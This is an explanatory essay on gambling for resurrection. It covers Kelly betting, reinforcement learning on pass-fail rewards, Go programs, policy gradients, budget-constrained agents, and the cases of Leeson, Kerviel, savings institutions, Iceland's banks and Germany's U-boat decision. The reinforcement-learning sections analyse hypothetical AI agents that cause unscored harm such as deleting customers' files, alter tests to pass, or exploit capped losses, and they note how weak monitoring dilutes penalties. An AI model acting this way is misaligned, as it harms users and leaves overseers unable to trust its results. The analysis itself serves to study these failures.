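*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) introduced the rule of staking a constant fraction of wealth. It describes a gambler who learns the results of games early, over an unreliable private wire, and can still bet at the old odds. Suppose the gambler wins an even-money bet 55% of the time. Staking everything on every bet gives the highest average wealth, which grows by 10% a bet. After ten such bets, a gambler who started with 1,000 dollars has 2,594 dollars on average. But only 0.25% of these gamblers have any money left, and each of them has 1,024,000 dollars.

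Kelly instead asked which fraction of wealth makes it grow fastest over many bets. A gambler who stakes a fraction s multiplies wealth by 1 + s after a win and by 1 − s after a loss. Over many bets, the share of wins settles close to p, so the average growth of the logarithm of wealth per bet is

g(s) = p ln(1 + s) + q ln(1 − s)

The expected logarithm of wealth is highest where its slope, p/(1 + s) − q/(1 − s), is zero. Solving for s gives s = p − q, which is 0.55 − 0.45 = 10%. If the chance of winning is one half or lower, as it is for even-money bets in roulette, the Kelly stake is zero.

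The table shows what happens to 1,000 dollars over 200 of these bets.

| Fraction staked | Average wealth | Wealth if exactly 110 bets win |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,712 | 2,118 |
| 10% | 7,316 | 2,723 |
| 20% | 52,485 | 973 |
| 30% | 369,356 | 39 |

Average wealth rises with the stake because a few very lucky gamblers become extremely rich. A gambler with the expected number of wins does best by staking 10%, roughly breaks even at 20% and loses almost everything at 30%, even though every bet is favourable.

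A Kelly gambler stakes a fraction of current wealth, so the stake falls after a loss. If the fraction is 10%, a gambler with 1,000 dollars stakes 100. If that bet loses, the next stake is 90, and if that loses too, it is 81. The gambler never tries to win back the loss in one bet, because staking 10% still makes the remaining money grow fastest.

Kelly's rule is equivalent to maximizing expected utility when utility is the logarithm of wealth. The logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so a bet with any chance of losing everything has an expected utility of minus infinity, and no prize can make up for that. The curve is also concave everywhere, so a fair gamble never looks attractive, as it can just below a pass mark. This protection against ruinous bets depends on the gambler bearing the losses. If someone else guarantees a minimum income, the worst outcome has a finite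 utility, and a large enough prize can justify risking everything.

A bettor who avoids ruin can still lose most of their money. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, reports a simulation in which bettors started with 1,000 and made 700 bets that each returned an average of 1.14 for every 1 staked. Of the 1,000 Kelly bettors, half finished with more than 17,269 and 166 with more than 100,000, but 130 failed to make a profit and one finished with 18. Among bettors who staked half as much, only 46 failed to make a profit and the worst result was 145, but only one finished with more than 100,000. Ziemba also notes that a Kelly bettor who borrows to bet can go bankrupt.

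### Samuelson's objection

Kelly showed that his gambler will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who stakes a different constant fraction, and stay ahead. The economist Paul Samuelson still rejected the rule. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), he denied that maximizing growth also maximizes, or nearly maximizes, an investor's expected utility in a long sequence of bets. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, he conceded that someone following Kelly's rule would almost surely beat him in the end, but said that his bets should suit his own taste for risk.

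An example from Samuelson's letters to Ziemba shows the difficulty. An investor can hold cash, which earns nothing, or a stock that is equally likely to quadruple or to fall to a quarter of its value. Kelly's rule puts half of wealth in the stock. Samuelson's more cautious investor, Harriet, has a utility of −1 divided by her wealth and does best with two ninths in the stock. If she invests half, each dollar becomes 2.50 or 0.625. The average of 1 divided by these two outcomes is exactly 1, so by her utility she is no better off than with cash. More rounds don't help, because the averages multiply and the product stays 1. Investing two ninths is worth as much to her as a certain gain of 11% a round.

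Kelly used the logarithm of the gambler's money because logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. His choice did not depend on how the gambler values money. If a gambler could bet 1 dollar a week but could not reinvest the winnings, Kelly recommended staking the whole dollar on the bet with the highest average return. He also accepted that in a game with a fixed end, the best stake depends on how much the gambler minds being broke. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* defends the logarithm on similar grounds, as a measure of the growth rate that one gambler experiences over time. Ziemba calls Samuelson's points theoretically correct but still recommends Kelly's rule, often with smaller stakes.

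*On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* concludes that Kelly's gambler may also take a very long time to get ahead when the bets are risky. After 200 bets in the 55% game, someone who stakes 10% has only about a 64% chance of being ahead of someone who stakes 5%, and it takes about 2,600 bets for that chance to reach 90%. Samuelson's objection holds however long the game lasts, but it concerns how much to stake in a favourable game. It gives a cautious investor like Harriet no reason to raise her stake after a loss.

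### The next stake after a loss

Suppose a gambler started with 1,000 dollars and has just lost 100. The best next stake depends on the game and the aim.

| Game | To get back to 1,000, with no deadline | For long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Roulette | 100, then 200 and 400 if the losses continue | Nothing |
| Even-money bet that wins 55% of the time | The smallest allowed | 90 |

At roulette, a gambler who raises the stake gets back to 1,000 dollars about 88% of the time and otherwise loses the remaining 900. Escalation is the best plan for getting back to 1,000, but it loses about 21 dollars on average, so it is a mistake for growing wealth. In the favourable game, 1-dollar bets are almost certain to recover the 100 dollars, although they take about 1,000 rounds on average. A gambler who tries to recover the whole loss with each bet stakes 11% of wealth, then 25% and then 67% if the losses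 continue. Without a deadline, this is a mistake both for recovering the loss and for growing wealth.

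## Reinforcement learning on pass-fail outcomes

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, making choices that earned more reward more likely. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the average reward equals the probability of passing. A program that maximises average reward therefore maximises its chance of passing, and nothing else about the attempt affects the reward.

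Suppose an AI agent can do a task in two ways. A safe method succeeds 30% of the time. A risky method succeeds 40% of the time, but in 5% of attempts it does some harm that doesn't affect the score, such as deleting a customer's files. The learner settles on the risky method because its average reward is 0.40 rather than 0.30. If each harm is as bad for the customer as H successes are good, the risky method is worth 0.40 − 0.05H to the customer, which is less than the safe method's 0.30 when H is above 2. The learner chooses the risky method however large H is.

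On an easier task, where the safe method might succeed 95% of the time and the risky one 85%, the same learner would choose the safe method. So it takes risks only on tasks where the safe method does badly. If the safe method never works, a risky method that works 1% of the time scores better, however much harm it does. The agent also has no reason to choose honest failure unless the scoring rewards it. When H is above 2, the pattern meets all four conditions of the test for gambling for resurrection. This assumes that the agent has practiced enough to learn the success rates and can tell hard tasks from easy ones.

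### Go programs

Go programs gave the clearest early demonstration. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The player who moves second receives extra points, called komi, as compensation. A win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty.

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. DeepMind first trained it to copy expert moves, then used reinforcement learning on the results of games it played against itself. A second network learned to predict the winner from a position. Because this training used only who won and not the margin, AlphaGo would choose a 99% chance of winning by 1.5 points over an 80% chance of winning by 20. When it was ahead, it played safe moves that gave up points, and commentators sometimes took these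 for mistakes. Okun reported from a 2017 Go summit in Wuzhen that AlphaGo had let the Chinese champion Ke Jie get within half a point of it.

AlphaGo fell behind in its fourth game against Lee. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis (2016) writes that AlphaGo had a strong position for the first half of the game, but that Lee then played a brilliant move 78 and AlphaGo made a mistake at move 79. According to 9to5Google, Hassabis also said that AlphaGo's evaluation did not register the mistake until about move 87. AlphaGo then played a run of strange moves and resigned after move 180.

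Mile Gu, a physicist at Nanyang Technological University, gave an explanation of AlphaGo's moves that amounts to gambling for resurrection. In his view, all the reasonable moves had a low chance of winning, so AlphaGo chose moves that would turn the game around unless Lee replied at exactly the right point.

In *Wishful Thinking*, Anders Kierulf, who wrote the Go program SmartGo, attributes the same moves to a flaw in AlphaGo's search. He points to moves 87 and 161, threats that Lee could easily answer. AlphaGo uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations and averages the results. Suppose a quiet move gives a 20% chance of winning, while a threat gives 90% if the opponent ignores it and 10% if the opponent answers correctly. If the search spends 80% of its simulations on the correct answer, the threat averages 26% and looks better than the quiet move. But the threat gives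 only a 10% chance against an opponent who is sure to answer correctly. Kierulf says the program should assume the best reply in such cases instead of averaging over replies.

The two explanations differ on whether the moves improved AlphaGo's chances. A threat that a professional can easily answer does not improve them, so Kierulf's explanation is more convincing for moves 87 and 161. On that explanation, they were errors rather than gambles. The problem was known before the match. In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, Tian and Zhu (2015) list it as a weakness of their own program, which, like others with the same kind of search, played bad moves when it was losing and then lost by more.

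A losing program can also play badly without making an error or gambling. *On Monte-Carlo tree search for deterministic games with alternate moves* (2017) notes that in a win-or-lose game, once the program estimates that it has lost, "any move is similarly desperate". If every move has a value of 0, the program has no reason to prefer a move that loses by 2 points to one that loses by 40. It may look as if it is seeking risk when it is indifferent to risk.

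Resigning is the Go equivalent of honest failure. A program that only maximises its chance of winning would never resign, because resigning makes that chance zero, so programmers add resignation as a separate rule. AlphaGo resigned when its estimated chance of winning fell below 20%. Tian and Zhu's programs resigned if they lost all of 1,000 simulated endings by at least 10 points.

### Putting the score back

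One remedy was dynamic komi, in which the program calculates with a compensation figure different from the real one. If it is losing, it gives itself enough imaginary points to make the game look close. It then plays solid moves that would lose narrowly, and can still win if the opponent makes a mistake later. Kierulf used this in SmartGo. Tian and Zhu used it only in games where the stronger player gives the other a head start of at least five stones. Dynamic komi would not have suited AlphaGo, because AlphaGo's second network predicted only who would win, not by how much.

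*Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017) gets around this with a network that estimates the chance of winning for many values of komi at once. The program has a range of win rates in which it regards the game as contested. If its estimate falls below that range, it looks for the komi that would bring it back to the lower edge, and if the estimate is above the range, it does the reverse. It then applies only a part of the difference:

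part applied = 1 / (1 + exp(8 × (i/361 − 0.45)))

where i is the number of the current move and 361 is the number of points on the board. The part is 97% at the start of the game, 80% at move 100, 30% at move 200 and under 5% at move 300. The imaginary points have almost gone by the end, when only the real result counts. A program that was still behind at that stage would face the original threshold again.

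KataGo, a later program, has a more direct remedy. It maximises a weighted sum of its chance of winning and the average of a curved function of the score. A simpler version that uses the score itself shows why this helps. Suppose a losing program can make a quiet move that wins 1% of the time and otherwise loses by 3 points, or a wild move that wins 1.5% of the time and otherwise loses by 20. Without a score term, it makes the wild move. That move raises the chance of winning by half a percentage point but lowers the average score by about 17 points, so the program makes the quiet move if each point is worth more than about 0.03% of a win. A tiny weight is enough because the chances of winning are so close. If the wild move won 20% of the time, the weight would have to be about 50 times as large.

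### What the policy gradient follows

People often say that outcome-based reinforcement teaches a model to gamble because it rewards risky attempts that happen to succeed. The policy gradient, the basic method for this kind of training, shows how far that is true.

A policy gives each action a a probability π(a), which depends on adjustable numbers θ. If action a earns m(a) on average, the policy's average reward is

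J(θ) = Σ π(a) m(a)

Training changes θ in the direction that raises J. The slope of π(a) equals π(a) times the slope of its logarithm, so

∇J(θ) = Σ π(a) m(a) ∇log π(a) = E[R ∇log π(a)]

where R is the reward for a single attempt. The learner can therefore make an attempt, multiply the slope of log π(a) by the reward it received, and move θ by a small multiple of the result. On average, this moves θ in the right direction.

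Suppose a safe method always scores 6, while a risky method scores 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, for an average of 3. Let p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ) be the probability of choosing the risky method, where h is the single number that training adjusts. The slope of the logarithm of the chosen method's probability, with respect to h, is 1 − p after a risky attempt and −p after a safe one. If p is one half, the possible updates are as follows.

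| Attempt | How often | Reward | Change in h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, succeeds | 15% | 10 | +5 |
| Risky, fails | 35% | 0 | 0 |
| Safe | 50% | 6 | −3 |

The lucky attempt receives the largest push, but the average change is 0.15 × 5 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.75, so on average training moves away from the risky method. In general, the average change is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two means. If the risky method always scored 3, individual updates would differ, but the average would still be −0.75. The variance makes training noisier but doesn't change its average direction.

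Training methods usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward so far, from the reward to reduce noise. With a baseline of 4.5, the three changes become +2.75, −2.25 and −0.75. Failed risky attempts now push h down, and the average change is still −0.75.

The same argument covers language models. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual framework, in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. The logarithm of an attempt's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, so a reward at the end multiplies the slope for every token. If an agent solves half of a problem honestly, alters a test to hide the unsolved half and passes, training reinforces the alteration as strongly as the honest work. But over many attempts, the alteration becomes more common only if attempts that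 include it earn more on average than attempts that don't.

So training on plain average reward does not produce a preference for variance, provided that the reward measures what is at stake. A pass mark breaks that condition. With a pass mark of 8, the safe method never passes and the risky one passes 30% of the time, so the average change in h is 0.25 × 0.3 = +0.075, towards the risky method. With the same learning rule and a pass mark of 5, the safe method always passes, and the average change is −0.175, towards the safe method.

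Leaving harm out of the score has a similar effect. In the example with the customer's files, a penalty of c for each harm makes the risky method's average reward 0.40 − 0.05c, so the learner's choice changes if the penalty is larger than the reward for 2 successes. If a monitor detects only one harm in ten, the penalty has to be larger than the reward for 20 successes.

### Keeping only the best attempts

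Some training methods generate many attempts, keep the best ones and train the model to imitate those. Suppose the model starts with an equal mix of the safe and risky methods. Then 15% of its attempts score 10, 50% score 6 and 35% score 0. If the developers keep the top 15%, they keep only the lucky risky attempts, and a model that copies them will always use the risky method. Its average score drops from 4.5 to 3.

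| Share of attempts kept | Risky attempts among those kept | Average score of a model that copies them |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | 3.0 |
| 20% | 75% | 3.75 |
| 30% | 50% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 30% | 5.1 |

Each round of selection makes the risky method more common if the share kept is smaller than the method's 30% chance of success, and rarer if the share is somewhat larger.

Choosing the best of several attempts at the same task has a similar effect. When attempts are drawn from the equal mix, the best of four is a risky one about 49% of the time, which leaves the mix almost unchanged, but the best of eight is risky 73% of the time. Choosing from more attempts therefore favors gambling more, even though each attempt is scored accurately.

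Risk-seeking policy gradients have this preference built in. They maximise the average score of the top share of attempts, not of all attempts. The learner ignores attempts that score below the cutoff for the top share and weights the update from each remaining attempt by how far its score exceeds the cutoff. If the learner keeps the top half in this example, the cutoff is 6. Lucky risky attempts get a weight of 4, safe attempts get a weight of 0, and failed attempts are ignored, so every update that changes anything favours the risky method. This continues until about 71% of attempts are risky, after which failures start to appear in the top half. The average score at that point is about 3.9, compared with 6 for a learner that follows the plain policy gradient to the end.

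These methods make sense when only the best result matters, such as when searching for a formula that fits some data. Someone who can try eight times and keep the best answer gets 6 from the safe method and an average of 9.4 from the risky one. The methods cause problems when developers train a model on its best attempts but users get only one attempt, because a single attempt with the risky method averages 3.

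A learner can also do the opposite and maximise the average of its worst attempts. The worst 15% of the equal mix are all failed risky attempts, so this objective pushes the model towards the safe method.

### Small samples

The policy gradient follows mean reward only on average, so luck can mislead a learner with little experience. The risky method has the higher average reward 30% of the time after one try of each method, and about 1% of the time after ten tries of each.

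In *Assessing AI Utility*, Ide, Blunt and Bouneffouf (2024) simulated a gambler who makes 1-dollar bets on a European roulette wheel. In each round the gambler can bet on a single number, a group of four or an even-money outcome, and all three bets lose an average of 2.7 cents. The study ran four simple learning algorithms and a player that chose at random for 10,000 sessions each. The random player was ahead after 50 rounds about 40% of the time, more often than any of the learners, and the gap was larger after 500 rounds.

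The learners rarely bet on the single number, which wins once in 37 spins. A learner that tries it ten times sees no win 76% of the time and has little reason to try it again. The random player chose it a third of the time. Ide and colleagues conclude that learning algorithms may favour low-risk options too much, but they measure success by whether a player finishes ahead, which is itself a threshold. All the players lost the same amount per dollar on average, and the random player was ahead more often because its results were more spread out. The learners became cautious because they learned from average reward rather than from whether they finished ahead.

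Limited experience makes long shots look worse than they are, but it makes methods with rare disasters look better. A method that causes harm in 5% of attempts, for example, has a 60% chance of causing none in ten attempts. A learner with few attempts will therefore often judge the method safer than it is, even if the score records the harm.

### Agents that must survive on a budget

So far each attempt has stood alone. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* studies agents whose rewards add to or reduce a budget, and who have to stop when it reaches zero. This is a version of the bandit problem, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between options with random payoffs. The agent's value with budget b at time t has two parts:

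value = average reward now, with losses capped at b + average future value if the budget stays above zero

The cap makes risk more attractive, while the second part, a form of franchise value, makes it less attractive. The paper proves that an agent with a large enough budget takes the option with the best average payoff. With a small budget and many rounds left, and under certain conditions on the payoffs, it takes the option most likely to let it keep playing. With a small budget and few rounds left, it can ignore the size of possible losses and choose by the gains alone.

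The paper's example is an AI assistant whose user will end the conversation if their satisfaction falls to zero. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give a very detailed one. The last column assumes the user has 10 points of satisfaction left and this is the final reply.

| Response | Effect on satisfaction | Average | Average with losses capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
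| Ask for more detail | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant gives the very detailed answer because a loss of 100 is no worse for it than a loss of 20. Changing the −100 to −1,000 would make no difference. The paper concludes that penalties do not work in this situation and the designer has to reward something else, which here means raising the reward for asking for more detail above 9. The designer would have to limit this increase to cases where satisfaction is low, since an assistant that always got more reward for asking than for answering would never answer.

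In the paper's gambler's problem, the agent chooses each round between a sure 1 and a coin flip for plus or minus 10. An agent with a budget of 1 and three rounds to play should flip first, because it then ends with 6.875 on average, compared with 6.5 if it takes the sure 1 first. If the agent's owner has to pay the debts it leaves behind, the agent's best plan gives the owner 1.25 on average, while taking the sure 1 every time would give 4. With ten rounds to play, the agent should begin with the sure 1, because if it lost the first flip it would miss too many later rounds.

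These results apply to ideal planners that know the odds. A learner would have to discover the same plan by practice, but the policy gradient would push it toward that plan because its rewards never include the debt.

The paper also tested five language models on the coin problem. Three were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3). The other two were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. With ten rounds, all five chose the sure 1. With three rounds, the reasoning models chose to flip, while the other two took the sure 1. When told to answer quickly, the reasoning models also took the sure 1. This suggests that models that calculate more are more likely to exploit a cap on their losses.

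The evidence is thin, however, and the paper says it did not aim for statistically significant results. Some answers also matched the theory for the wrong reasons. In the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right choice with a calculation that left out the last-round cap on losses, which it had included in the three-round game. The prompt also told the models to maximise expected returns and said that play stops when the money runs out, so choosing to flip may show only that a model solved the problem it was given.

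### Risk-taking before and after training

Published experiments that measure a language model's risk-taking before and after pass-fail training seem to be rare. Two recent studies come close.

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) compares models trained only to predict text with models trained further, including on human preferences, by fitting utility functions to the choices of each. It also tries to change a model's attitude to risk through prompts, examples and training on multiple-choice questions about financial, economic and operational risks. Because this training targets the attitude directly, a change would show that training can alter risk-taking, but not that rewarding a model for, say, passing software tests would alter it as a side effect.

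Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models a portfolio task. A language model chooses its next token by a formula with the same form as a standard economic model of choice, in which an option's probability rises with its utility. They could therefore read preferences from the scores a model assigns to its possible answers, instead of inferring them from many replies. All twelve models were averse to risk, though to different degrees. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, could give a model a particular attitude to risk.

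An agent that is generally risk-averse may still gamble for resurrection, because it may refuse a bet when it is ahead but take the same bet when it is behind. An experiment would have to test the model in both positions, before and after training, since an average could hide a change in one of them.

Buchanan and Foster found that the models' preferences changed with the wording of the prompt, and that their relative liking for two options could change when a third was added. An experimenter would therefore have to measure how much a model's choices vary with wording alone, and attribute only larger changes to the training. Training a second copy of the model on the same tasks for the same time, but with rewards that count partial success and harm, would help separate the effect of the pass mark from the effect of further training.

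## Case histories of traders, banks and war leaders

The agents in the models know the odds and exactly where the line is. Traders, bankers and war leaders rarely know that much, so applying the four-part test to them means working out what they stood to lose and what they believed at the time.

### Nick Leeson at Barings

Nick Leeson ran the Singapore futures business of Barings, a London merchant bank. A futures contract commits two parties to trade at a fixed price on a later date. Leeson's main job was to buy futures on one exchange and sell the same futures on another at a slightly higher price. This earns small profits at almost no risk, because each purchase has a matching sale. He also ran the office that recorded and settled his own trades.

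Brown and Steenbeek used exchange data and the official inquiries to reconstruct what Nick Leeson did at Barings. On 3 July 1992, two days after the business started trading, he opened account 88888, supposedly for correcting small errors. Within a week he ordered a software change that kept the account out of the market activity reports. During 1993 he moved losses into it so that his other accounts looked profitable, which made him a star inside the bank. At one point he was £6 million down, and he kept increasing his position until a rise in the market in July wiped out the loss. He later wrote that he was using the account again the following Monday, and that "it became an addiction". After October 1993 he never recovered his losses.

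The Independent (1995) took his losses for each period from the British inquiry.

| Period | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1993 | £21 million |
| January to June 1994 | £93 million |
| July to December 1994 | £92 million |
| January and February 1995 | £619 million |

In January 1995 Leeson traded 90,000 contracts through the account, up from 2,051 in July 1992. An earthquake struck Kobe on 17 January, and Japanese share prices fell. He responded by buying more futures on the Nikkei, the main index of those prices, until he held almost half of the outstanding March contracts. On 23 February Barings could not pay the deposits that the Singapore exchange demanded, and it collapsed three days later. The Chancellor of the Exchequer told Parliament that the total loss was £827 million (Hansard, 1995).

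From October 1993, Leeson fits the four-part test well. He was behind a line, because he could close the account safely only by winning everything back. Further losses made little difference to him, since discovery would end his career whether he had lost £20 million or £200 million, and Barings bore the loss. He took more risk as failure approached. Brown and Steenbeek found that his net position in the final month rose with his losses, and that he sold only modest amounts, when he was ahead.

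It is harder to show that Leeson's bets had a poor average return. He argued that his buying would push prices up. Between November 1994 and the earthquake, Nikkei futures cost only about half a point more in Singapore than in Osaka, with the index above 15,000. He may still have lifted both markets, because other traders would have carried any larger effect over to Osaka. But a trader who holds almost half of the contracts can't sell them without pushing the price back down, so a higher price would have done him little good.

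Leeson's early months fit gambling for resurrection less well. He started hiding trades before he had any large loss to recover, and he started again after he had won everything back. An agent who gambles only to escape failure should stop once the losses are recovered. His remark about addiction suggests a psychological cause, although his reputation as a star also gave him a reason to keep producing false profits.

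Leeson also sold options, which brought in cash immediately but exposed him to a large loss if the market moved sharply. Like the insurance that Bank of America sold, the options could not have rescued him by themselves, but the cash helped pay the deposits on his futures, which could have. His options were worth about $178 million to him at the end of 1994 but had turned into a loss of about $108 million by the end of February 1995.

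Edward Kane and a co-author later suggested that Barings' managers may have known about Leeson's position and let him expand it as their only chance to avert disaster. The dates make this less plausible. If someone had stopped him at the end of January 1995, the loss would have been about a quarter of its final size, and Barings could probably have absorbed it. The bank therefore had a much safer way out than Leeson did until a few weeks before it collapsed.

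### Jérôme Kerviel at Société Générale

Jérôme Kerviel was a trader at the French bank Société Générale. In *Mission Green* (2008), the bank's internal inspectors traced his hidden trades back to 2005, when he bet about €10 million on shares in the insurer Allianz. His bets on European share indexes began to grow quickly in January 2007. In the table, "short" means he gained if prices fell, and "long" means he gained if they rose.

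| Date | Position in index futures |
|---|---|
| 24 January 2007 | €0.85 billion, short |
| End of February 2007 | €2.6 billion, short |
| End of March 2007 | €5.6 billion, short |
| 30 June 2007 | €28 billion, short |
| 31 October 2007 | €30 billion, short |
| 31 December 2007 | None |
| 18 January 2008 | €49 billion, long |

Kerviel closed the first large position in August and the next in November, and finished 2007 with a hidden profit of about €1.5 billion. The bank discovered the long position on 20 January 2008 and took three days to sell it, at a loss of €6.4 billion. The 2007 profit reduced the bank's net loss to €4.9 billion.

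He hid his risk by entering false trades that seemed to cancel the real ones. The inspectors counted 947 of these. He also hid profits by inventing losses. In March 2007, for example, he entered a false purchase of 2,266,500 shares in a solar company at €63 each and a false sale of the same number at €53, which produced an imaginary loss of €22.7 million.

Kerviel was far ahead at the end of 2007, so it is hard to describe his long position of January 2008 as a last chance to escape failure. A further win could not have protected him from dismissal over his hidden trades, since he would have had to hide it too. This makes it hard to argue that he was gambling to save his job, even though his managers would have dismissed him for the trades despite the money they had made. He may, however, have been chasing losses by the middle of January.

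Kerviel's positions also grew when he was unsupervised, rather than when he was in trouble. His manager left on 12 January 2007, and nobody supervised him directly until April, by which time his position had passed €5 billion. The inspectors found no sign that he stole money and concluded that he used hidden profits to raise his declared earnings and therefore his bonus. According to International Business Times' *SocGen controls lacked depth* (2008), he received €60,000 for 2006, asked for €600,000 for 2007 and got half of that. Such a bonus rewards risk whether the trader is ahead or behind, so limited liability and a taste for risk explain his case better than gambling for resurrection does.

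### American savings institutions

Ordinary risk-taking, rather than gambling for resurrection, might explain a case like Kerviel's. For the American thrifts of the 1980s, the main alternative explanation is the looting that Akerlof and Romer described, in which an owner who can take out more than the thrift is worth has no reason to care whether its loans are good.

Lenient accounting rules let owners take more money out of a thrift. Suppose a thrift owes its depositors $3.8 billion and has mortgages with a face value of $4 billion that would sell for only $3 billion. Another thrift takes it over for nothing, which lowers the buyer's true income by about $80 million a year at an interest rate of 10%. But the rules let the buyer count the $1 billion gap between the mortgages' face value and market value as income over about seven years, or $143 million a year. They also let it record the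 $800 million shortfall as an asset called goodwill and write this off over forty years, at $20 million a year. After subtracting the write-off and the $80 million loss, reported income rises by $43 million a year, which the owners can pay out as dividends for seven years without needing any luck. Thrifts recorded $15 billion of goodwill in 1982 alone.

Some loans also seem to have been designed to fail. At Empire Savings and Loan in Texas, a group of developers and thrift owners sold land back and forth at rising prices so that a friendly appraiser could justify lending more than the land was worth. The loans included enough money to pay their own interest for several years, so both sides could report profits and collect fees long before anyone defaulted. Akerlof and Romer ask whether the thrift could have survived under any turn of events. Gambling for resurrection requires at least one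 outcome in which it could, and they find it hard to imagine one for lending like this.

The size of the losses is weaker evidence for looting. Akerlof and Romer estimate that the crisis would have cost about $60 billion, rather than $140 billion, if every thrift had behaved like the depositor-owned ones. Shareholder-owned thrifts expanded their assets more than fourfold between 1982 and 1987, while depositor-owned thrifts hardly grew. But shareholders gain from gambling as well as from looting, so the comparison doesn't distinguish between them.

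Akerlof and Romer report that many honest developers in Dallas judged what land was worth from its price, which looters were pushing up with borrowed money. In their model, if only a tenth of ordinary buyers can judge the true value for themselves, looters raise the price ten times as much as they would if every ordinary buyer could. An honest lender could have made the same mistake as the developers, so a loan that looks hopeless afterwards may have looked reasonable when the lender made it.

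### Iceland's banks

Iceland's three largest banks collapsed on three successive days in October 2008. Baldursson and Portes argue in *Gambling for Resurrection in Iceland* that the banks began gambling the year before. When financial markets seized up in August 2007, the banks lost much of their access to new borrowing. They grew anyway, when a cautious bank would have shrunk and held on to its foreign currency. They also lent heavily to their own shareholders to refinance the shareholders' investments, and bought their own shares to stop the price from falling. A month before the collapse, all three reported having plenty of cash.

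The banks' purchases of their own shares look most like a bet on resurrection. A bank that does this gives up cash it may need for an asset that has value only if the bank survives. Creditors lose more if the bank fails, but the purchases improve the chance that lenders stay confident a little longer. Whether the banks took more risk because they were in trouble is less clear, since they had also expanded rapidly before August 2007. The best evidence that they did is their lending to owners and related borrowers, which increased greatly from September 2007.

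The same loans are also the best evidence for looting. New Economic Perspectives' *Finance Refuses to Take Akerlof and Romer Seriously about Looting* (2014) accuses Baldursson and Portes of citing the looting theory while ignoring it. On this view, the people who controlled the banks had a sure way to profit, so they didn't need to gamble.

The loans were a gamble if the banks made them to keep the shareholders' companies from failing and bringing down the banks, and looting if the shareholders took the money out and nobody expected repayment. Both could have happened at the same bank, and a rising total of loans to owners is consistent with either.

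### Germany in 1917 and 1918

By the end of 1916 the First World War was a stalemate, and Germany was likely to lose slowly because its enemies had more people and resources. Its leaders considered unrestricted submarine warfare, which meant sinking ships bound for Britain, including neutral ones, without warning. They knew this might bring the United States into the war. In *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats*, a collection of documents about the decision, Gay (2026) notes that Germany had often backed down when earlier sinkings caused crises with Washington. On 9 January 1917 its leaders decided to go ahead.

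Goemans and Fey use this decision as the main test of their model of war leaders. They argue that German leaders needed a peace good enough to keep them in power, and that Britain would not offer one even though its government understood the danger from submarines. Goemans told the University of Rochester (2017) that the leaders saw no other way to get the victory they needed for domestic reasons. If that is right, they would have lost office after a poor peace almost as surely as after a defeat, so they had little more to lose by gambling. Germany's retreat in earlier crises also fits the model, because it suggests its leaders accepted the risk of war with the United States only once their prospects had worsened.

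The German navy's forecast is the main evidence against this reading. The navy estimated that submarines would force Britain out of the war within months, so many of the leaders concluded that American entry would not matter. Anyone who believed the forecast would have expected the campaign to turn out better on average than waiting, and for them the decision was an error rather than a gamble for resurrection. The historian Holger Herwig describes the leaders as euphoric in the spring of 1917. Submarines sank 540,000 tons of shipping in February, reached the target of 600,000 in March, and sank 841,118 in April. Britain nevertheless held out, after organising its merchant ships into protected convoys.

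Some historians object that in this decision the civilian government gave in to the army. *Germany's Fateful Gamble* (Sass, 2017) recounts that at the January meeting the generals Hindenburg and Ludendorff pressed for the campaign and the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, reluctantly agreed. In Goemans and Fey's model a single leader chooses the gamble to stay in office, but here the head of the government was reluctant and the two generals were popular with the public. The argument can still work if the generals or the emperor feared what would happen to them after a disappointing peace, but this takes evidence about each of them.

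Germany had a less risky option in American mediation. A German parliamentary committee reported in 1920 that the chancellor, the emperor and the army command had themselves encouraged President Wilson to mediate in 1916. Whether Wilson could have obtained acceptable terms is disputed. Waiting was also a better option than the leaders could have known in January 1917, because revolution in Russia and mutinies in the French army soon weakened two of Germany's enemies.

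The United States declared war on 6 April 1917 but needed about a year to put a large army into the field. In spring 1918 Germany launched a great offensive to win before the Americans arrived in strength. Gay calls this offensive a second roll of the dice. It pushed the Allies back but did not defeat them, and it used up Germany's best troops. At the end of September the generals told the emperor that the war was lost.

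Germany's spring offensive of 1918 had the deadline and rising stakes of a gamble for resurrection, but its average outcome may not have been worse than that of waiting. More American soldiers arrived every month, so a leader who cared only about Germany might also have attacked. The case for calling it a gamble for resurrection depends on whether Germany could have negotiated a tolerable peace the winter before, and whether its leaders refused because they would have lost power.

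### What cases can establish

Case histories are good for establishing the order of events. For example, Leeson's positions grew after his losses did, and Kerviel's grew while he had no manager. Case histories can also rule out ignorance of the rules, because a trader who enters 947 false trades knows he is breaking them. But concealment alone doesn't show that a trader is trying to escape losses, since Kerviel hid a profit as carefully as Leeson hid his losses.

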